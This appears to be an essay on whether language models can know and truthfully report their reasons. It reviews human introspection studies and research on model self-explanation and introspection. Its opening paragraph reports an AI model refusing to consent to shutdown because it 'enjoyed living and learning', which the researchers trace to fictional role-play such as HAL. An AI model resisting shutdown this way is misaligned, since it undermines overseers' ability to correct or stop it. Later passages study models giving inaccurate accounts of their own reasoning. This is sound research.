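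Grosse and colleagues describe another possible example. A user asked an AI assistant whether it consented to being shut down. It refused and gave the reason that it enjoyed living and learning. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage they found was a scene in which a computer called Hal says it enjoys working with people and pleads with a departing crew. Another influential passage showed a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing comes from imitation. If so, the assistant would have given this reason whether or not it enjoyed anything. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training data and did not examine the assistant's fine-tuning, so the passages are only a clue to the origin of its reply.

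Even a good origin explains success only on problems like those in training. A model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on correct search records for mazes without loops solved none of 1,000 cave-like mazes. It also solved only 5 of 100 grids that left the start and the goal in open space, often writing extremely long search records for what should have been a trivial problem. Similarly, if no train in a model's training data ran past midnight, nothing in its training favoured a method that turns 24:15 into 00:15. Even if its steps were sound and well learned for the 14:40 train, the same steps could still give the wrong time for the 22:40.

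## Can a model tell us what its reasons were?

Most users will never edit a model's written steps, probe its activations or search its training data. If they want to know why it answered 16:15, they will ask it. We normally learn people's reasons the same way, and we believe their answers unless something looks wrong. For Anscombe, reasons are what we elicit when we ask people to explain themselves, and their answers don't rest on observed regularities.

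A model's after-the-fact explanation would deserve the same trust if the model had a way of knowing its reasons that readers of the conversation lack. Psychologists have asked to what extent even people have such a way of knowing their own reasons.

### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In its best-known study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

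Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and explained the choice anyway. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as the genuine ones, and later interviews suggested that participants had missed the swap rather than being too polite to mention it.

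The effect, known as choice blindness, also occurs with taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers. They then asked participants to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

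Critics have weakened Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the researchers expected. It also objects to one of their main kinds of evidence, that outside observers often explain a person's behaviour the same way the person does. This agreement could mean that both are guessing, but both could also be right. If a man says he took off his coat because he was hot, an onlooker will probably give the same reason, but the man didn't have to watch himself to know it.

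The stocking study has another weakness. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The order of the stockings, like Adede's remark about the dog, may have helped cause a shopper's choice without being her reason for it. For example, the order may have made the last pair feel softer. A shopper who chose that pair because it felt softest, and said so, would have given her reason correctly but missed one cause of her choice.

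This defence doesn't work for choice blindness. If a participant praises the earrings on a face he rejected, the earrings can't be why he chose the other face. People can therefore sincerely give reasons they never had. But we don't conclude that they had no reasons for their original choices, because we have other evidence of people's reasons. For example, someone who says he is running to catch the 14:40 will stop running if he hears that it has been cancelled. Likewise, Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 in an addition doesn't show that it answered for no reason.

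### Access, inference and invention

Suppose the model answers 16:15 and then explains, "I added 35 minutes to 15:40." This explanation may be true because the model has privileged access to what it did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know you are hungry without looking at yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

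The model may also have inferred the correct explanation as an outsider would, from the fact that models usually answer such questions by adding. Finally, the model may have recalled 16:15 from a timetable and invented "I added" because it is the usual explanation for such an answer.

Inference and invention can be the same process with different luck. If a model adds in 80 per cent of cases, recalls the answer in the rest, and always says that it added, then 80 per cent of its explanations are true. But they tell the user nothing about which cases are which. What matters is the difference

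P("I added" | it added) − P("I added" | it recalled),

with the same text in both cases. For this model the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. Since the same text always yields the same activations, researchers can make the comparison only by intervening in the model or by training it differently.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a real case in which a model reported something true about itself without privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens, after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the model's reports followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting, so a reader could have made the same judgement.

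### What would have changed the answer?

An explanation usually implies that some change to the question would have changed the answer. If the model answered 16:15 because the train leaves at 14:40, a later departure should have given a later arrival. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights could identify such changes. Each model answered a question, then tried to rewrite it so that its answer would change to one the researchers had specified. The researchers then gave the model the rewritten question in a new conversation.

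In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and finally adds gummy worms until the weight doubles. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the right answer 22. Given the changed problem in the new conversation, it answered 26. The total is 2(3*x* + 2), where *x* is the first weight, so the model should have changed the first weight to 3.5 pounds.

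The rewritten question led to the intended answer in only 0 to 13 per cent of cases on mathematics problems, and in 42 to 99 per cent when the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Both results provide little evidence about self-knowledge. Anyone can turn a favourable review into a hostile one without knowing anything about the model that will read it. On the mathematics problems, the researchers had told the models to give only the answer, so a model could rewrite a problem correctly and still calculate the answer incorrectly.

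In a second version of the test, the models first identified the parts of the question that had led to their answer, then changed only those parts. On decisions such as whether to give someone a loan, the success rate fell for all seven models, and from 90 to 47 per cent for the 70-billion-weight Llama. This suggests that the parts the models identified were often not enough to decide the answer. However, most of the models' successful rewrites also changed less of the text than before, and smaller changes are less likely to reverse a decision.

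### Does a model know itself better than others do?

To detect privileged access, researchers need to compare a model's account of itself with an outsider's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an early comparison by Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did so better than another model with the same information about that behaviour.

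But a model may predict that it would answer 16:15 by working out the answer, as you might predict your reply to "what is 7 times 8?" by doing the multiplication. Binder's team accepted that the results were consistent with this. Predicting this way would still give the model an advantage over outsiders, who might work out a different answer. But we would learn only what the model would answer, not why.

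Other comparisons conflict. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that a model needs much less training data to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models made judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's stated judgements predicted the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they predicted the probabilities other models assigned.

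A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues also discuss, comes closer to asking for reasons. The researchers fine-tuned models to make choices by giving each feature of the options a randomly generated weight. A model choosing between train tickets, for instance, might score each ticket as

score = *w*₁ × price + *w*₂ × journey time + *w*₃ × number of changes,

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the importance weights. (The tickets are an invented example.) When the researchers asked how much each feature counted, the models reported the weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people generally care about.

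Plunkett's team noted, however, that the models may have stored this knowledge during training and observed nothing while choosing. Someone who knows he was brought up to be frugal can correctly say that price matters to him. He may still buy a particular ticket because it was first on the list, and explain that he bought it because it was cheap. A model with only stored knowledge of its preferences could make the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a model can know its habits, but not that it can tell which reason decided a given answer.

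### Planting a thought

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first released in 2025, tests whether models are aware of a momentary internal state. The prompt told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds. In some trials but not others, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the models' activations. The models detected some of the injections and gave few false alarms. They could not have inferred from the conversation which trials had an injection.

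Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and meets three other conditions. First, the report must depend on the internal state it describes. Second, that influence must stay inside the model, so the model can't simply infer its state from its own earlier output. Third, the model must register that it is in the state before or while reporting it. If an injected pattern for "love" merely makes a model write "love", the model has not recognised the pattern.

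Singh and colleagues doubt that the injection experiment meets the last requirement, because a simple alarm could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. In Lindsey's trials, "a researcher altered my activations" was true exactly when "something is unusual" was true, so Singh and colleagues added a condition that separates the two. In this condition, a "gaslight" prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations.

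Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, so they used open ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but often reported an injection in the gaslight trials too. When the models were also given the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and still favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. An outsider reading the conversation would have found the manipulation immediately, because it was in the text, so the models' self-reports were worse than ordinary inference.

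Singh and colleagues also describe an objection from Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models detect that something is wrong but cannot identify the injected concept. This objection matters more for stated reasons than the difference between an injection and a prompt does. If a teacher's note pushes a model towards 16:05, the model needs to detect that the note is influencing its answer, and detecting only that it is in an unusual state doesn't help much.

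*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed activations while keeping the visible text the same, and identified components that affect whether a model reports the change and where in the text it places it. This is evidence that an internal change can cause a model to report it. But a change that a researcher introduces is much simpler to report than the reasons for an answer.

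Training may improve such reports, but a model can also learn to give correct reports without using the internal signals they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports of simple internal signals had this effect. Changing the signal during training, so that the correct report changed with it, reduced the problem. The same problem could arise if developers rewarded a model for saying "I added" whenever it had added. The model might learn to say "I added" in response to questions about trains, even when it had recalled the answer.

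### When the question changes the answer

Asking a model for its reasons before its answer means it has no finished answer to justify, but it may also change the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a survey about affordable housing as if they were American residents with a given party identity and housing status (renting, paying a mortgage or owning outright). Three models answered matched questions in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a short explanation, and a short explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often the choice in each explanation format differed from the choice given alone, with 360 comparisons per cell.

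| | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

An explanation can't affect a choice the model has already written, so the first column mostly shows how much the choices vary by chance. Chance variation accounts for about two-thirds of Phi-4's changes, but few of Qwen's and almost none of Gemma's. Writing the explanation first also lowered average support for the housing, by 0.16 points on a four-point scale for Qwen and 0.36 for Gemma.

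The explanations mentioned distance from the respondent's home more often when they came before the choice, by 32 percentage points for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Writing about distance may have made it count for more in the choice. But Gemma's choices changed the most even though its mentions of distance increased the least, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of the explanations caused the changes.

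The effect seems to depend on the model's training. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, such as one with a 70 per cent chance of $100. Asking for an explanation affected conversational models much more than models trained to reason, probably because the reasoning models write out their reasoning anyway. Surprisingly, the choices were typically closest to those with the highest expected payoff when the researchers asked for a one-sentence explanation, rather than a mathematical explanation or none.

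Asking a model for its reasons can create a ground for its answer. Suppose a model would have supported a housing project if asked only for its choice. If it is asked to explain first, it might write that the building would be an eighth of a mile away, and this sentence becomes part of the text from which it produces its choice. If it then opposes the project because of the distance, the distance may be its ground. But we can't learn from this why the model would have supported the project if it hadn't been asked to explain.

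The same can happen when the request comes after the answer. A model that recalled 16:15 may do the sum only because the user asks why, and rely on it from then on. People do this too. Ge and colleagues cite evidence that putting reasons into words can change people's judgements and preferences, and someone who has never thought about why she supports a policy may arrive at her reason while answering the question. Calling such a reason "elicited" is slightly misleading, because it suggests that the reason was already there.

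### Who needs privileged access?

Of the four views on whether stated reasons can be a model's grounds, only Anscombe's requires a model's explanations to be more than correct inferences. If a model can only work out its reasons as an outsider would, its explanation rests on regularities in how such answers usually come about. Anscombe said a person's explanation does not rest on such regularities.

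A mechanism that monitored the model's activations wouldn't quite match her account either, because she did not think that people find their reasons by observing events inside themselves. Singh and colleagues mention a theory of self-knowledge closer to hers, in which people answer the question "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. If asked why it thinks the train arrives at 16:15, a model could likewise consider the departure time and the journey time instead of its own activations. It would then give good grounds for the answer, but it would have answered on those grounds only if what it finds convincing now is also what led it to 16:15 earlier. That still needs testing.

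On Lewis's view, the steps must have helped to produce the answer in the right way, and researchers can investigate this without asking the model. Defenders of the by-product view could accept that a model's self-reports are perfectly accurate and still deny that the model has reasons. A fuel gauge depends on how much petrol is in the tank, but nobody thinks that a car has reasons. For Brandom, giving a reason commits the speaker to it, wherever it came from, so a model could misreport how it got 16:15 and still treat the sum as a reason.
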